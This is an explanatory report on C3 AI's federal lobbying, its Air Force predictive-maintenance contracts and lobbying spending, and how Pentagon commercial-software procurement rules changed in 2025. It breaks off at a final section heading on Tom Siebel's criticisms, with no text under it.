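# C3 AI's federal lobbying on AI procurement and defense acquisition

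## What does C3 AI sell to the US government, and why do buying rules matter to it?

C3 AI (legally C3.ai, Inc.) is a software company in Redwood City, California, that sells artificial intelligence applications to large companies and government agencies. Tom Siebel founded it in 2009, after building the sales-software company Siebel Systems, and listed it on the New York Stock Exchange in December 2020. Since 2023 the company has filed federal lobbying reports, mostly about defense spending bills and AI in defense, and Siebel has publicly criticized how the military buys software.

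A few large government customers can matter a great deal to C3 AI because the company is shrinking. Revenue fell from $389.1 million in fiscal 2025 to $250.3 million in fiscal 2026, which ended on April 30, 2026, while the net loss grew from $288.7 million to $470.4 million. In *Letter to Shareholders* (2026), which opens the company's annual report, Siebel called the year "a failure of execution" and said that neither the product nor the market was at fault. According to EconoTimes' *C3.ai Withdraws Fiscal 2027 Full-Year Guidance as SueWallSt Investigates Potential Claims* (2026), revenue for the quarter ended October 31, 2026 was $53.2 million, down from $75.1 million a year earlier, and C3 AI withdrew its full-year forecast.

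### Predictive maintenance and PANDA

C3 AI's main defense product, C3 AI Readiness, forecasts when aircraft parts will fail. Suppose software of this kind monitors a valve that regulates hot air drawn from a transport aircraft's engine. Sensors log the valve's temperature and pressure on every flight, mechanics log inspections and replacements in a second system, and a third system tracks spares. The software first has to join all the records for each valve. C3 AI's main technical selling point is how its platform handles this step. A developer describes an object such as an asset, an alert or a work order, and the platform generates the database connections that programmers would otherwise write by hand.

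A statistical model then learns from valves that have already failed. If pressure in those valves tended to drift downward beforehand, a valve that now shows the same drift gets a higher estimated chance of failure, say 20% within the next fifty flight hours. Suppose a planned replacement costs $10,000 and a breakdown away from base costs $100,000 in emergency parts, labor and a lost mission. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.20 × $100,000, or $20,000, so early replacement is cheaper. At a 5% chance of failure, the expected cost of waiting is only $5,000, so the valve stays in. To replace a valve, planners issue a work order, send a spare to the right base and have mechanics fit it while the aircraft is already on the ground. The savings depend on accurate forecasts, because too many false alarms lead mechanics to throw away working valves and too many misses leave aircraft breaking down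 as they did before.

The Air Force's Rapid Sustainment Office, which looks for faster and cheaper ways to keep aircraft flying, uses C3 AI's software in a system called PANDA, short for Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant. In a 2025 press release, C3 AI described PANDA as the office's system of record for predictive maintenance, meaning its authoritative source for such data. PANDA monitors components on hundreds of aircraft, including the B-1B bomber, the KC-135 tanker and the C-5, C-17 and C-130J transports, according to the release. According to Siebel's annual report, the Readiness product is used on more than 15 types of aircraft.

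There is less evidence of results. C3 AI's chief technology officer, Ed Abbo, said in the 2025 release that the system could raise aircraft availability "by up to 25%", a best-case projection. The company also says PANDA has already improved availability and cut costs, but the release contains no measurements.

C3 AI has other federal business. Siebel's annual report describes products for searching records about people and their relationships, combining intelligence sources, and planning supply lines under attack. It names the Missile Defense Agency and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office as customers. *Turnaround on track*, C3 AI's September 2026 results release, lists new agreements with the Department of War (a second name the administration has used for the Department of Defense since September 2025), the Marine Corps, the Defense Logistics Agency and the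 Department of Agriculture.

C3 AI's revenue from the US government is harder to establish. The company calls federal customers a "significant and growing segment" of its business. For the quarter ended January 31, 2026, it reported a rise in bookings, the value of newly signed contracts, in a category that combines federal, defense and aerospace customers. It attributed the gain partly to international adoption, and its customer list for the quarter includes a NATO agency and Britain's Royal Navy. Growth in that category therefore does not measure the US government's share of revenue.

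### Two agreements and the money behind them

One of the two agreements behind the dollar figures most often attached to C3 AI's defense work is a five-year production agreement the company announced in December 2021. It allowed any part of the Pentagon to acquire C3 AI's products and services for modeling and simulation. The headline of the release valued the agreement at $500 million, but the body gives no dollar figure. Washington Technology's *C3 AI secures $500M software delivery agreement*, a trade-press report based on the release, said the company had "booked" a $500 million contract. Five years from the announcement is December 2026, and the release mentions no option to extend.

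The second agreement pays for PANDA. Its ceiling was originally $100 million, but the Rapid Sustainment Office raised it to $450 million in 2025. The agreement runs through October 2029. C3 AI reported that work on PANDA had "fully utilized" the original $100 million.

A ceiling is the most that the government may spend under an agreement. An obligation is money that it has legally committed. Suppose an agency signs an agreement with a $100 million ceiling and then orders one year of software for $15 million. It has obligated $15 million. It can order up to $85 million more without negotiating a new agreement. That option is worth something to the seller, but the agency may never use it, and the seller has no claim to the remaining money.

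Neither of C3 AI's announcements states an obligated amount. The phrase "fully utilized" suggests that the Air Force committed close to the first $100 million, but this is inferred from the company's wording, not taken from a government record. The 2021 announcement does not support even a rough estimate. Adding the two headline numbers to get $950 million would be a mistake because both appear to be upper limits and the agreements may overlap. The 2021 release names the Rapid Sustainment Office among existing users, and neither release explains whether spending under one agreement can count toward the other.

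The 2025 increase in the Air Force ceiling, $350 million, was larger than C3 AI's contracted future revenue from all its commercial and government customers, which was $203.1 million on April 30, 2026, according to Siebel's annual report. The two figures do not measure the same thing, because contracted revenue leaves out usage charges and any sum that a customer can cancel without a significant penalty. If the Air Force spent the full $350 million evenly from mid-2025 to October 2029, C3 AI would receive about $80 million a year, or nearly a third of its fiscal 2026 revenue. The company therefore has a strong interest in what determines how much of a ceiling becomes actual orders.

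### How the Pentagon can buy software

Under a standard contract, officials follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, and the Pentagon's supplement to it. They write down what they need, invite proposals, score them and choose a winner, and a losing bidder can file a protest. For custom development, the government often pays the contractor's costs plus a fee. The wording of the requirement matters a lot, because if officials ask for a team to develop a maintenance system over several years, a company that already sells one may have nothing suitable to bid.

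A commercial purchase follows a simplified part of the same rulebook. This part covers products of a type that customers outside government use, if the seller has sold or offered them to the public, and it allows some modification for government needs. Officials generally pay a fixed price, accept much of the seller's usual license and do not demand detailed data on the seller's costs. Commercial-first acquisition is the policy of looking for such a product before paying for custom development. Congress wrote a preference of this kind into law in 1994, so the current dispute is mostly about how faithfully agencies apply it.

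An other transaction agreement, or OTA, is exempt from most of these procurement rules. Congress created OTAs to attract companies that avoid ordinary defense contracts, and the Pentagon uses them mainly for prototypes. If officials chose the prototype's developer competitively and the prototype succeeded, they may award the follow-on production work without another competition. C3 AI's 2021 agreement was a production OTA. OTAs appeal to software companies because they offer a quicker route from a successful trial to wide use, although each office that wants the software still has to find the money for it.

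Congress provides that money in two steps. An authorization act sets policy and approves programs, and an appropriations act provides the funds. The main authorization act for defense is the yearly National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which is also where Congress usually rewrites the Pentagon's buying rules. Congress can authorize a program and then appropriate less for it, or nothing. So a company that wants easier commercial purchasing will watch the NDAA, while one that wants money for aircraft maintenance software also needs the appropriations bill.

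According to C3 AI's annual report, government customers often sign one-year subscriptions because of their budget cycles, and shutdowns have delayed both demand and payment. Agencies may also have the right to end a contract for their own convenience, according to the report.

### What a lobbying report contains

Companies that try to influence these decisions may have to disclose their lobbying. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995, an organization that employs its own lobbyists must register with Congress once its lobbying expenses exceed $16,000 in a quarter, the current threshold. An outside lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 in a quarter. An employee counts as a lobbyist after making more than one lobbying contact and spending at least a fifth of their working time for that client on lobbying over three months. In the executive branch,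 only contacts with senior officials such as political appointees, generals and admirals count, so an ordinary sales call to a contracting officer usually falls outside the law.

Everyone who registers then files an LDA report each quarter. The filer, called the registrant, names the client, the lobbyists, the issues and bills they worked on, and the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted. An outside firm reports its income from the client. A company that files for itself is both registrant and client, and reports its expenses. Both round their estimates to the nearest $10,000. The form does not require the filer to disclose its position on an issue, which officials it met or how much it spent on each subject, so a report can show that a company lobbied on the NDAA without showing what it wanted changed.

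### Why C3 AI gains when agencies buy

C3 AI earned 91% of its revenue in fiscal 2026 from subscriptions and 9% from professional services. It has already paid to write its software, so each additional agency that subscribes adds revenue at comparatively little extra cost. When an agency commissions custom software instead, the money goes to whoever supplies the programmers. If the government pays for all of the development, it normally gets broad rights to the code, and other agencies can then use it without paying for it again.

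In its annual report, C3 AI likewise identifies its main competition as "do-it-yourself" systems that organizations build internally, often with help from firms such as Accenture, Lockheed Martin and Booz Allen Hamilton. C3 AI, which sells the alternative, says these projects frequently fail. The passage concerns customers in general, but all three firms are large federal contractors, and Booz Allen is also C3 AI's partner in selling to the Pentagon.

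C3 AI has reason to care about the buying rules because a stronger preference for commercial software would let companies like it compete for more of the Pentagon's software spending. That preference would not guarantee C3 AI any sales, since every rival with a product on the market would benefit too.

"Finished software" is also becoming a less accurate description of what C3 AI sells. Customers had already built almost two-thirds of the applications on its platform, with the company's support. Then in December 2026 Siebel announced a change in what the company sells. "C3 Code, our Enterprise AI application builder, is the product," he said in the earnings release, as EconoTimes reported. 24/7 Wall St.'s *C3.ai CEO Siebel declares C3 Code the company's only product* (2026) quoted him as calling this "the most important change to our business model" since he founded the company. C3 Code generates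 applications from instructions in ordinary language. It can qualify as a commercial product as readily as a finished application can, so C3 AI would still benefit from a commercial-first rule. But an agency that bought C3 Code to create its own maintenance system would be building software as well as buying it.

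## How much has C3 AI reported spending on lobbying, and whom has it paid?

C3 AI reported about $1.5 million in federal lobbying expenses between the spring of 2023 and March 2026. Its reported quarterly spending rose in steps from $20,000 to $205,000. Part of the money went to CGCN Group, a Washington lobbying firm, and part apparently went to a second, unidentified firm.

These amounts come from data services that copy LDA reports, not from the original filings. Legilist lists the in-house reports, which C3 AI files for itself, from the fourth quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Quiver Quantitative, a financial-data service, lists reports posted from July 2023 to October 2025, including those of outside firms, but does not name the filers. The two services agree on every in-house amount they both list, but Quiver Quantitative lacks the $60,000 report for the first quarter of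 2024.

### The quarterly figures

| Quarter | In-house report | CGCN Group | Unidentified filer | Left for in-house work (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2023 | $20,000 | none listed | none listed | $20,000 |
| Q3 2023 | $60,000 | none listed | none listed | $60,000 |
| Q4 2023 | $60,000 | none listed | none listed | $60,000 |
| Q1 2024 | $60,000 | none listed | none listed | $60,000 |
| Q2 2024 | $130,000 | $50,000 | none listed | $80,000 |
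| Q3 2024 | $130,000 | $80,000 | none listed | $50,000 |
| Q4 2024 | $130,000 | $80,000 | none listed | $50,000 |
| Q1 2025 | $130,000 | $80,000 | none listed | $50,000 |
| Q2 2025 | $205,000 | $80,000 | none listed | $125,000 |
| Q3 2025 | $205,000 | $80,000 | $75,000 | $50,000 |
| Q4 2025 | $205,000 | not found | not found | unknown |
| Q1 2026 | $205,000 | not found | not found | unknown |

The in-house reports total $140,000 for 2023, $450,000 for 2024 and $745,000 for 2025. Legilist's series ends before the reports for the second and third quarters of 2026, which were due in July and October.

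The first two amounts in the table appear only in Quiver Quantitative's list, but treating them as in-house reports is a fairly safe inference. C3 AI's in-house lobbyist, Henry Murry, joined in June 2023, according to his profile, *Henry Murry*, on The Org, which publishes company organization charts. A $20,000 expense would fit a quarter in which he worked for only a month. Legilist also counts 13 C3 AI filings in all, which would match its ten quarterly reports, these two and an initial registration.

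The amounts look more like fixed budgets than fresh estimates. C3 AI reported exactly $130,000 four times in a row and then exactly $205,000 four times in a row, although lobbying work on defense bills varies with the congressional calendar. Filers are also supposed to round to the nearest $10,000, but C3 AI did not round the $205,000. The most likely explanation is that most of the total consists of a salary and monthly retainers, which don't vary with the workload.

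C3 AI's reported lobbying spending was still $205,000 in the first quarter of 2026, despite the company's financial trouble. On February 25 the company announced that it would cut 26% of its workforce and about 30% of its annual non-employee costs, according to Bloomberg Law's *C3.ai to Cut 26% of Workforce Following CEO Transition* (2026). Fees to lobbying firms would fall under non-employee costs. But only five weeks of the quarter remained, so the unchanged spending is weak evidence that C3 AI exempted lobbying from the cuts. The report for the second quarter would be a better test.

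### Why adding up the reports gives too much

A company's in-house lobbying report is supposed to cover everything the company spends on lobbying, including fees to outside firms. If a company pays its own lobbyist $50,000 in a quarter and an outside firm $80,000, the company reports $130,000 in expenses and the firm reports $80,000 in income. Adding the two reports gives $210,000, which counts the firm's $80,000 twice.

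For the third quarter of 2025, the three C3 AI reports add up to $360,000. If the $205,000 in-house figure already includes both firms, the company's actual spending was $205,000, and $50,000 of that was left for its own lobbyist and related costs:

$205,000 − $80,000 − $75,000 = $50,000

The in-house report gives only a total, so this split is an inference, but several details support it. C3 AI's in-house figure rose from $60,000 to $130,000 in the quarter when CGCN first reported income from the company. It rose again in the second quarter of 2025 by exactly $75,000, the amount that the unidentified filer later reported. Subtracting the amounts in the outside reports leaves $50,000 in four of the six quarters for which those reports are available. That is a plausible quarterly cost for one lobbyist, and Legilist names only one. If the $205,000 were all in-house spending, C3 AI would be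 spending $820,000 a year on a one-person lobbying operation.

Two quarters fit less well. In the second quarter of 2024, the subtraction leaves $80,000. CGCN may have started partway through that quarter, which would explain its lower first payment, and C3 AI may have reported what it expected to pay for a full quarter. In the second quarter of 2025, the subtraction leaves $125,000, because C3 AI's figure rose one quarter before the first $75,000 report appears. The second firm may have started work that spring, with its first report missing from Quiver Quantitative's list. C3 AI may also have spent the additional money on something else, and the matching amounts may be a coincidence.

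The reports that C3 AI and its outside firms posted during 2025, which cover the fourth quarter of 2024 through the third quarter of 2025, add up to $1,065,000. C3 AI's in-house reports for the same four quarters total $670,000. The larger figure would be correct only if C3 AI had left payments to those firms out of its own reports, contrary to the rule.

### The lobbyists

Quiver Quantitative omits the filers' names, so the firm behind each amount has to be inferred, partly from how the client's name is written. Quiver Quantitative's *Lobbying Update* on the $80,000 report for the fourth quarter of 2024 names the client as "C3.AI INC." Its *Lobbying Update* on the $130,000 report for the first quarter of 2025 uses "C3.AI", as Legilist does for the in-house reports, which suggests that C3 AI filed that report itself. The $80,000 reports are also consistent with the figures for CGCN on Congress.wiki,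 a site that summarizes lobbying data. It lists $320,000 for the firm over four filings, an average of $80,000.

No similar evidence shows who filed the $75,000 report, which was posted on October 20, 2025. It lists only defense as an issue, while the other two reports posted that day list both defense and the computer industry. CGCN is the only outside firm Congress.wiki names. The original filing would show who submitted the report.

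Filers must also disclose whether a lobbyist has recently worked for Congress or held a senior post in the executive branch. According to Legilist, Murry held two junior positions in the office of Representative Adrian Smith, a Nebraska Republican. He was a staff assistant and a legislative correspondent, an aide who typically answers constituents' letters. According to The Org, he later spent eight years at The Cohen Group, the consulting firm of former defense secretary William Cohen, and served for a time as Cohen's aide. He is now C3 AI's vice president of government relations.

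Congress.wiki lists five CGCN lobbyists on the account: Ja'Ron Smith, Jill Hamaker, John Stipicevic, Sam Geduldig and Scott Riplinger. It does not give their earlier government posts. The number of lobbyists is a poor measure of the amount of work, because a firm lists everyone who lobbied for a client during the quarter, however briefly. C3 AI was paying CGCN $80,000 a quarter, or about $27,000 a month, for the whole team.

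### The political action committee

C3 AI also has a political action committee (PAC), through which its employees and executives can pool money for political campaigns. Federal law bars corporations from contributing their own funds to candidates for Congress. A company may sponsor a PAC and pay its running costs, but the money for candidates must come from voluntary donations, capped at $5,000 per person per year. PAC spending is therefore separate from the lobbying expenses in the table, which C3 AI pays from its own funds.

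The PAC raised $469,793 and spent $252,665 in the 2024 election cycle, according to ProPublica's *C3.Ai Inc. Pac*, which compiles its federal campaign filings. It reported no receipts in 2023 and took in $203,305 in the first three months of 2024, when C3 AI's lobbying expenses were $60,000. If all the money raised in 2024 came from individuals giving within the legal limit, there were at least 94 donors.

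The PAC did about 98% of its spending between July 1 and October 16, 2024, before the November election. The totals do not show who received the money or how much went to candidates, so they cannot show whether the PAC favored members of the committees that write defense bills. The PAC ended the year with $217,129 in cash.

Murry was the PAC's treasurer during that cycle, so the same person handled C3 AI's lobbying and its campaign money, which is common and legal. C3.ai Inc. PAC's *Statement of Organization* (2026), filed on July 15, 2026, names Amy Irvine Whiley as treasurer. The filing does not give a reason for the change or show whether Murry has left the company or stopped lobbying for it.

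### Former officials at the top of the company

C3 AI has also recruited Washington insiders whom the lobbying data do not list as its lobbyists. The most important for procurement is Stephen Ehikian, who became chief executive on September 1, 2025. His previous job was acting administrator of the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates many of the contracts other agencies use to buy commercial products, including software. Before entering government, he built two software companies and sold both to Salesforce.

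In announcing the appointment, C3 AI (2025) said that Ehikian had driven "the modernization of the federal procurement process" at GSA and had been responsible for carrying out the president's AI Action Plan. The company was praising its own new hire and gave no details of what he had changed, but the announcement shows that it considered his government experience a selling point. The directors who welcomed him in the announcement included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and John Hyten, a retired general and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

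Siebel remained executive chairman when Ehikian became chief executive. About eight months later, in May 2026, Siebel returned as chief executive and Ehikian became president.

Federal law generally lets a former official join a government contractor but limits what he can do there. Ehikian may never represent C3 AI before the government on a contract or other specific matter that he worked on personally and substantially in office. For specific matters that were pending under his responsibility in his last year, the ban lasts two years. For one year after leaving, senior officials, who normally include agency heads, also may not contact their former agency to seek official action. For Ehikian, that year ended no later than September 2026.

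All three rules restrict contact with the government on an employer's behalf, so they generally allow a former official to advise colleagues on how agencies buy software and whom to approach. The one-year ban applied to GSA and not to the Pentagon, where C3 AI does most of its reported lobbying. A separate procurement law can forbid an official from taking a contractor's pay for a year, but only if he had certain roles in awarding or managing that contractor's contracts above $10 million. C3 AI's announcement does not mention any C3 AI contract that Ehikian handled at GSA, and there is no evidence that he broke any of these rules.

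Ehikian could have discussed policy with officials without appearing on the lists of C3 AI's lobbyists. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least one-fifth of their working time, and a chief executive could meet a number of generals and members of Congress without reaching that threshold.

The same gap in disclosure applies to Kevin McCarthy, the former Speaker of the House, who joined C3 AI's advisory board in June 2024. C3 AI said he would help expand its business "among all levels of government" and build relationships with allied nations. McCarthy had left Congress at the end of 2023, and former House members may not lobby Congress for a year after leaving, but that rule does not cover strategic advice to a company. He was appointed in the same quarter that CGCN first reported income from C3 AI and the company's own reported lobbying spending jumped, which suggests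 that C3 AI was expanding its Washington operation in several ways at once.

### Small next to other AI companies

C3 AI spends much less on lobbying than the best-known AI developers. In the first quarter of 2026, it reported spending $205,000, about an eighth of Anthropic's $1.6 million and about a fifth of OpenAI's $1 million. The gap with Anthropic was growing. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and more in the first half of 2026 than the $3.1 million it spent in all of 2025.

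Anthropic also lobbies on a wider range of issues than C3 AI, including export controls and AI safety standards. Because Anthropic lobbies on Pentagon procurement too, C3 AI is competing for attention with a much larger lobbying operation even on C3 AI's main issue.

Scale AI, which sells data labeling and other AI services to the Pentagon and intelligence agencies, is a closer match. It spent $3.15 million over four quarters and had 38 active lobbyists, according to Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying. C3 AI reported $820,000 for the four quarters through March 2026, and the data services list six lobbyists for it. The true ratio of Scale AI's spending to C3 AI's may be smaller if Legis1 added outside firms' reports to Scale AI's own.

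*K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports that lobbying firms took in more than $53 million from AI-related work in the first quarter of 2026, 36% more than a year earlier. C3 AI's entire reported spending that quarter would amount to about 0.4% of that sum. "AI-related" is a loose category because companies in nearly every industry now lobby on AI. Joel Richard, who chairs the technology practice at the lobbying firm Invariant, told Bloomberg Government that some want a market advantage and others want government contracts.

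The $820,000 is also small relative to C3 AI's business, at about 0.3% of its revenue for fiscal 2026, which covers almost the same twelve months. One more software order of the size agencies place under the PANDA agreement could bring in many times that amount, so lobbying would not have to succeed often to be worth the expense.

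## What has C3 AI lobbied for, and what became of it?

C3 AI's lobbying reports list AI in defense and the yearly bills that fund and direct the military. The wording quoted from the reports doesn't identify any change in the law that the company wanted. Since early 2025, Congress and the Trump administration have pushed the Pentagon toward commercial software. That suits C3 AI, but no public evidence connects the push to its lobbying.

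### The issues by period

The earliest quotable wording is from the $80,000 report for the fourth quarter of 2024, which CGCN probably filed. According to Quiver Quantitative, the report covered "Issues related to AI (artificial intelligence) in the defense industry" and four bills. These were the Senate and House versions of the fiscal 2025 NDAA (S.4638 and H.R.8070) and of the defense appropriations bill for the same year (S.4921 and H.R.8774).

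The $130,000 report for the first quarter of 2025 is probably C3 AI's own. Quiver Quantitative quotes it as listing "Issues related to artificial intelligence in the defense industry", the same two appropriations bills and, separately, "Issues related to artificial intelligence." The quoted text does not include the NDAA, so the evidence that C3 AI lobbied on the fiscal 2025 NDAA comes from the report of an outside firm whose link to C3 AI is an inference.

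For the following year, only a paraphrase is available. According to Congress.wiki, CGCN lobbied for C3 AI on AI in the defense sector and on "Department of Defense spending bills for 2026". Strictly, that means the appropriations bills, but people often call the NDAA a spending bill too. It is therefore unclear whether C3 AI lobbied on the fiscal 2026 NDAA, which made the biggest recent changes to the Pentagon's buying rules.

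None of this wording mentions commercial software, procurement rules or government agencies' adoption of AI. Reports for other quarters might, but no such C3 AI filing has been found.

CGCN's lobbyists sometimes name procurement in their filings. A *Lobbying Report* (2025) signed by Mike Nielsen on April 19, 2025 lists Sam Geduldig, John Stipicevic and Scott Riplinger, who also worked on C3 AI's account. It includes "Issues pertaining to government procurement of software generally" and the FoRGED Act, a Senate proposal to simplify defense buying. The client was almost certainly not C3 AI, since the report also covers copyright, foreign trade and worker retraining. The contrast with C3 AI's filings is slight evidence that its account was more about defense budgets and AI programs than about buying rules. But clients differ in how much detail they want in a public filing, and "AI in the defense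 industry" is broad enough to include procurement.

Congress.wiki says that CGCN lobbied Congress and names no federal agency that it contacted. Quiver Quantitative's two extracts and Legilist's list of in-house reports don't give the offices contacted. The defense subject matter doesn't show whether anyone lobbied the Pentagon itself, because a company can discuss the Air Force's budget entirely with congressional staff.

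### What happened to the bills

Congress rarely passes the House or Senate version of a large defense bill as first written. Negotiators usually write a compromise and often attach it to a different bill, so the bill numbers in a lobbying report may not appear on the final law.

| Bills | Where C3 AI's lobbying appears | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 NDAA (S.4638, H.R.8070) | Q4 2024 report, probably CGCN's | A compromise became law in December 2024 as H.R.5009 |
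| Fiscal 2025 defense appropriations (S.4921, H.R.8774) | Q4 2024 report, probably CGCN's; Q1 2025 report, probably in-house | The House passed its bill, the Senate never voted on its own, and both died in January 2025 |
| Fiscal 2026 defense appropriations (H.R.4016, S.2572) | Congress.wiki's summary of CGCN's reports; bill numbers inferred | A compromise became law in February 2026 as part of a larger spending package |

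Congress replaced the failed fiscal 2025 appropriations bills in March 2025 with a continuing resolution, a law that mostly extends the previous year's funding with some adjustments. It came without the detailed explanatory statement in which Congress normally directs how the Pentagon divides its money among programs. If C3 AI had been seeking an instruction about a particular maintenance program, it would usually have appeared in that statement.

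The wording of a report can also reveal little about the lobbying done in a given quarter. The two bills expired when the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025, but C3 AI's report for the first quarter of 2025 still lists both. Its lobbyist may have used the old bill numbers as shorthand for the fiscal 2025 budget, which Congress was still settling, or may have copied the text from the previous quarter's report.

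### What a bill number leaves out

The fiscal 2025 defense appropriations bill covered more than $800 billion of spending. Several parts of it could have mattered to a company selling maintenance software, though nothing shows that C3 AI lobbied on any of them:

- The Air Force's operation and maintenance account, which pays for much of the upkeep of aircraft and could pay for a software subscription.
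- Research money for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, a C3 AI customer.
- A pilot budget category that lets selected programs develop, buy and maintain software with a single type of money. Normally these activities draw on separate accounts, which fits poorly with a product that the seller updates every few weeks.
- Instructions in the committee reports that accompany the bill, for example telling a military service to expand predictive maintenance or explain why it has not.

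A lobbyist asking for more research money and one fighting a cut to the maintenance account could file the same words.

The reports are also vague about contacts. Filers complete one page for each broad subject, such as defense, and list all the bills, chambers and agencies involved. A fairly specific *Lobbying Report* (2025), signed by Nell Dillard on April 1, 2025, lists "software procurement and acquisition policy" under the appropriations bills and names both chambers of Congress, the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Navy and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But it does not show which Navy official the lobbyist contacted, or whether they discussed software, since the same page also covers the NDAA. C3 AI's original reports should contain the same kind of list of institutions, which could at least show whether its lobbyists approached the Pentagon.

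Filers do not have to divide their lobbying fees by issue, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) points out. C3 AI could therefore have spent nearly all its lobbying money on one provision of one bill.

An NDAA listing is especially hard to interpret because the bill attracts so many unrelated proposals. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology lobbying group Chamber of Progress, called it "the last train leaving the station in 2025" in Bloomberg Government's *Year-End Defense Bill Lures Lobbyists Looking to Hitch a Ride* (2025). Even the AI provisions in the version the Senate passed in October 2025 covered logistics, operational readiness, cybersecurity and oversight, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). A company that sells maintenance software could have lobbied on those provisions without any interest in how contracting officers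 choose a supplier.

### How commercial-first acquisition developed

Congress and the Pentagon have changed what contracting officers must do before choosing custom software over an existing product. For example, an Army officer who needs software that forecasts failures in helicopter gearboxes might have to choose between a subscription that would need some adaptation and a system that another company would write from scratch over three years.

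The basic rule comes from the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994. Before inviting bids, the officer must research the market and, as far as practicable, describe the job ("forecast gearbox failures") instead of a particular design. If a commercial product can do the job, perhaps with modifications, the officer should buy it "to the maximum extent practicable". That phrase leaves room for judgment, so an officer who concludes that the subscription cannot handle the Army's data can still pay for custom development.

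Courts can enforce the rule. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, sued the Army in 2016 for seeking a custom-built intelligence system without properly considering commercial products. Palantir won, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2018. The ruling required the Army to find out whether a commercial product could meet its needs before going ahead, but it did not give Palantir the contract. In August 2025 the same court limited who can bring such a case. It ruled against Percipient.ai, which wanted the government to use its software within a larger project but had not bid on the project itself. C3 AI could face the same obstacle if an agency hired a large contractor to run a maintenance program and the contractor chose to build its own software.

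In a memo of March 6, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the software acquisition pathway, a set of rules for developing software in frequent small releases, the Pentagon's preferred route for software development. Officials following the pathway were to use commercial solutions openings and OTAs by default. In a commercial solutions opening, the officer publishes a problem and companies propose ways to solve it. The helicopter officer could therefore describe the gearbox failures, see the subscription working and negotiate a trial without first writing a long specification. The memo did not forbid custom development, and the pathway can make custom work faster too. But a company like C3 AI has an advantage because it can demonstrate a product immediately, while a rival may have only a plan.

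President Trump then made custom purchases harder to approve at all federal agencies. Under his April 16, 2025 executive order on commercial solutions, an officer who wants something noncommercial must explain in writing why no commercial product will do, attach the market research and get approval from a senior procurement official. A week earlier, he had ordered the Pentagon to prefer commercial products and OTAs. The officer in the example could still choose the three-year project, but someone more senior would now have to agree that the subscription was inadequate. Companies cannot sue to enforce the April 16 order, so a disappointed seller would still have to rely on the 1994 act.

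In November 2025 Hegseth announced a broader overhaul and told officials to look to commercial products first. He said the Pentagon should be willing to accept an 85% solution and improve it later. This may matter more to the helicopter officer than the extra paperwork does. A subscription that covers most but not all gearbox types fails a strict reading of the requirement, but Hegseth's approach could let the officer buy it and add the rest over time.

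Congress put parts of the overhaul into the fiscal 2026 NDAA, which became law in December 2025 as Public Law 119-60. The act puts senior officials called portfolio acquisition executives in charge of groups of related programs and gives them more freedom to move effort between those programs. It also raises the contract value at which companies must certify detailed cost data, from $2.5 million to $10 million, and exempts many companies new to defense work from some accounting requirements. Commercial purchases were already exempt from certified cost data, so these last two changes do less for a finished product. They help more when a contracting officer is unsure whether a heavily adapted product still counts as commercial.

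Manufacturers often control the information the military needs to repair its own equipment. Both chambers' versions of the fiscal 2026 bill would have helped the military obtain it, but negotiators dropped the language from the final act. The proposal could have affected C3 AI, because better access might have given maintenance software more data to learn from. C3 AI's position on it, if it had one, is unknown.

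By late 2026 the commercial preference rested on the 1994 act, supplemented by the executive order's approval requirement and Hegseth's instructions. A president or defense secretary could withdraw the order or the instructions without Congress. The administration had also rewritten the Federal Acquisition Regulation, and agencies had begun using the new text through temporary deviations from the old rules. An officer can still commission custom software but has to do more to justify it. It is hard to know how often senior officials refuse such requests, because under the order agencies report on their compliance to the White House budget office, not to the public.

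### Who else wanted these changes

Larger and more visible companies were pressing for similar reforms. The Cipher Brief describes a House Armed Services Committee hearing in California on September 16, apparently in 2024, at which executives from Palantir, Shield AI, Skydio, Applied Intuition and Saildrone testified on how the Pentagon buys technology. It does not name C3 AI among the witnesses.

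Some of their requests would have suited C3 AI. Brandon Tseng, the president of Shield AI, which makes software for autonomous aircraft, complained that the military often gets whatever software a hardware contractor's subcontractor supplies. He wanted hardware and software to compete separately. He also proposed spending 25% of acquisition money over the next three years through a system that starts from a problem instead of a fixed requirement. Peter Ludwig of Applied Intuition argued that the Pentagon should not buy software the way it buys hardware, because software is never finished.

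The committee's leaders already supported acquisition reform. Its chairman, Mike Rogers, opened the hearing by criticizing the Pentagon's "historic aversion to moving fast and taking on risk". Rogers and Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, introduced their own acquisition reform bill in June 2025, and much of it went into the House version of the NDAA. C3 AI's reported lobbying spending rose in the same quarter. But given the leaders' existing support and the several better-known companies also making the case, the timing is weak evidence of C3 AI's influence.

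Lobbying reports show other companies working on the same bills, though not always for the same reasons. BigBear.ai, which sells AI for military and security decisions, listed the fiscal 2026 NDAA and defense appropriations bills in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Quiver Quantitative. Congress.wiki's *2025 fourth_quarter Filing* shows that a client interested in surveillance towers and rocket motors also lobbied on the Pentagon's "acquisition policy". Anthropic reported lobbying on AI procurement and Defense Department procurement in early 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its models, which a rule directing officers to buy commercial products would not settle. Its interest in procurement therefore probably included the conditions a seller can impose.

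No evidence has surfaced that C3 AI's lobbying had influence, such as a proposed amendment that later appeared in a bill, or a lawmaker or official crediting the company with an idea. The closest thing is a claim in *C3.ai Doubles Down on Federal AI* (Kaushik, 2025) that the company's bookings from federal, defense and aerospace customers rose 89% year over year in the quarter ended October 31, 2025, and made up about 45% of all its bookings. Management attributed the growth to agencies prioritizing off-the-shelf AI. If that is right, C3 AI benefited from the government's shift toward commercial products, but it would have benefited whether or not it had lobbied for that shift.

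## What does Tom Siebel say is wrong with Pentagon procurement, and is he right?

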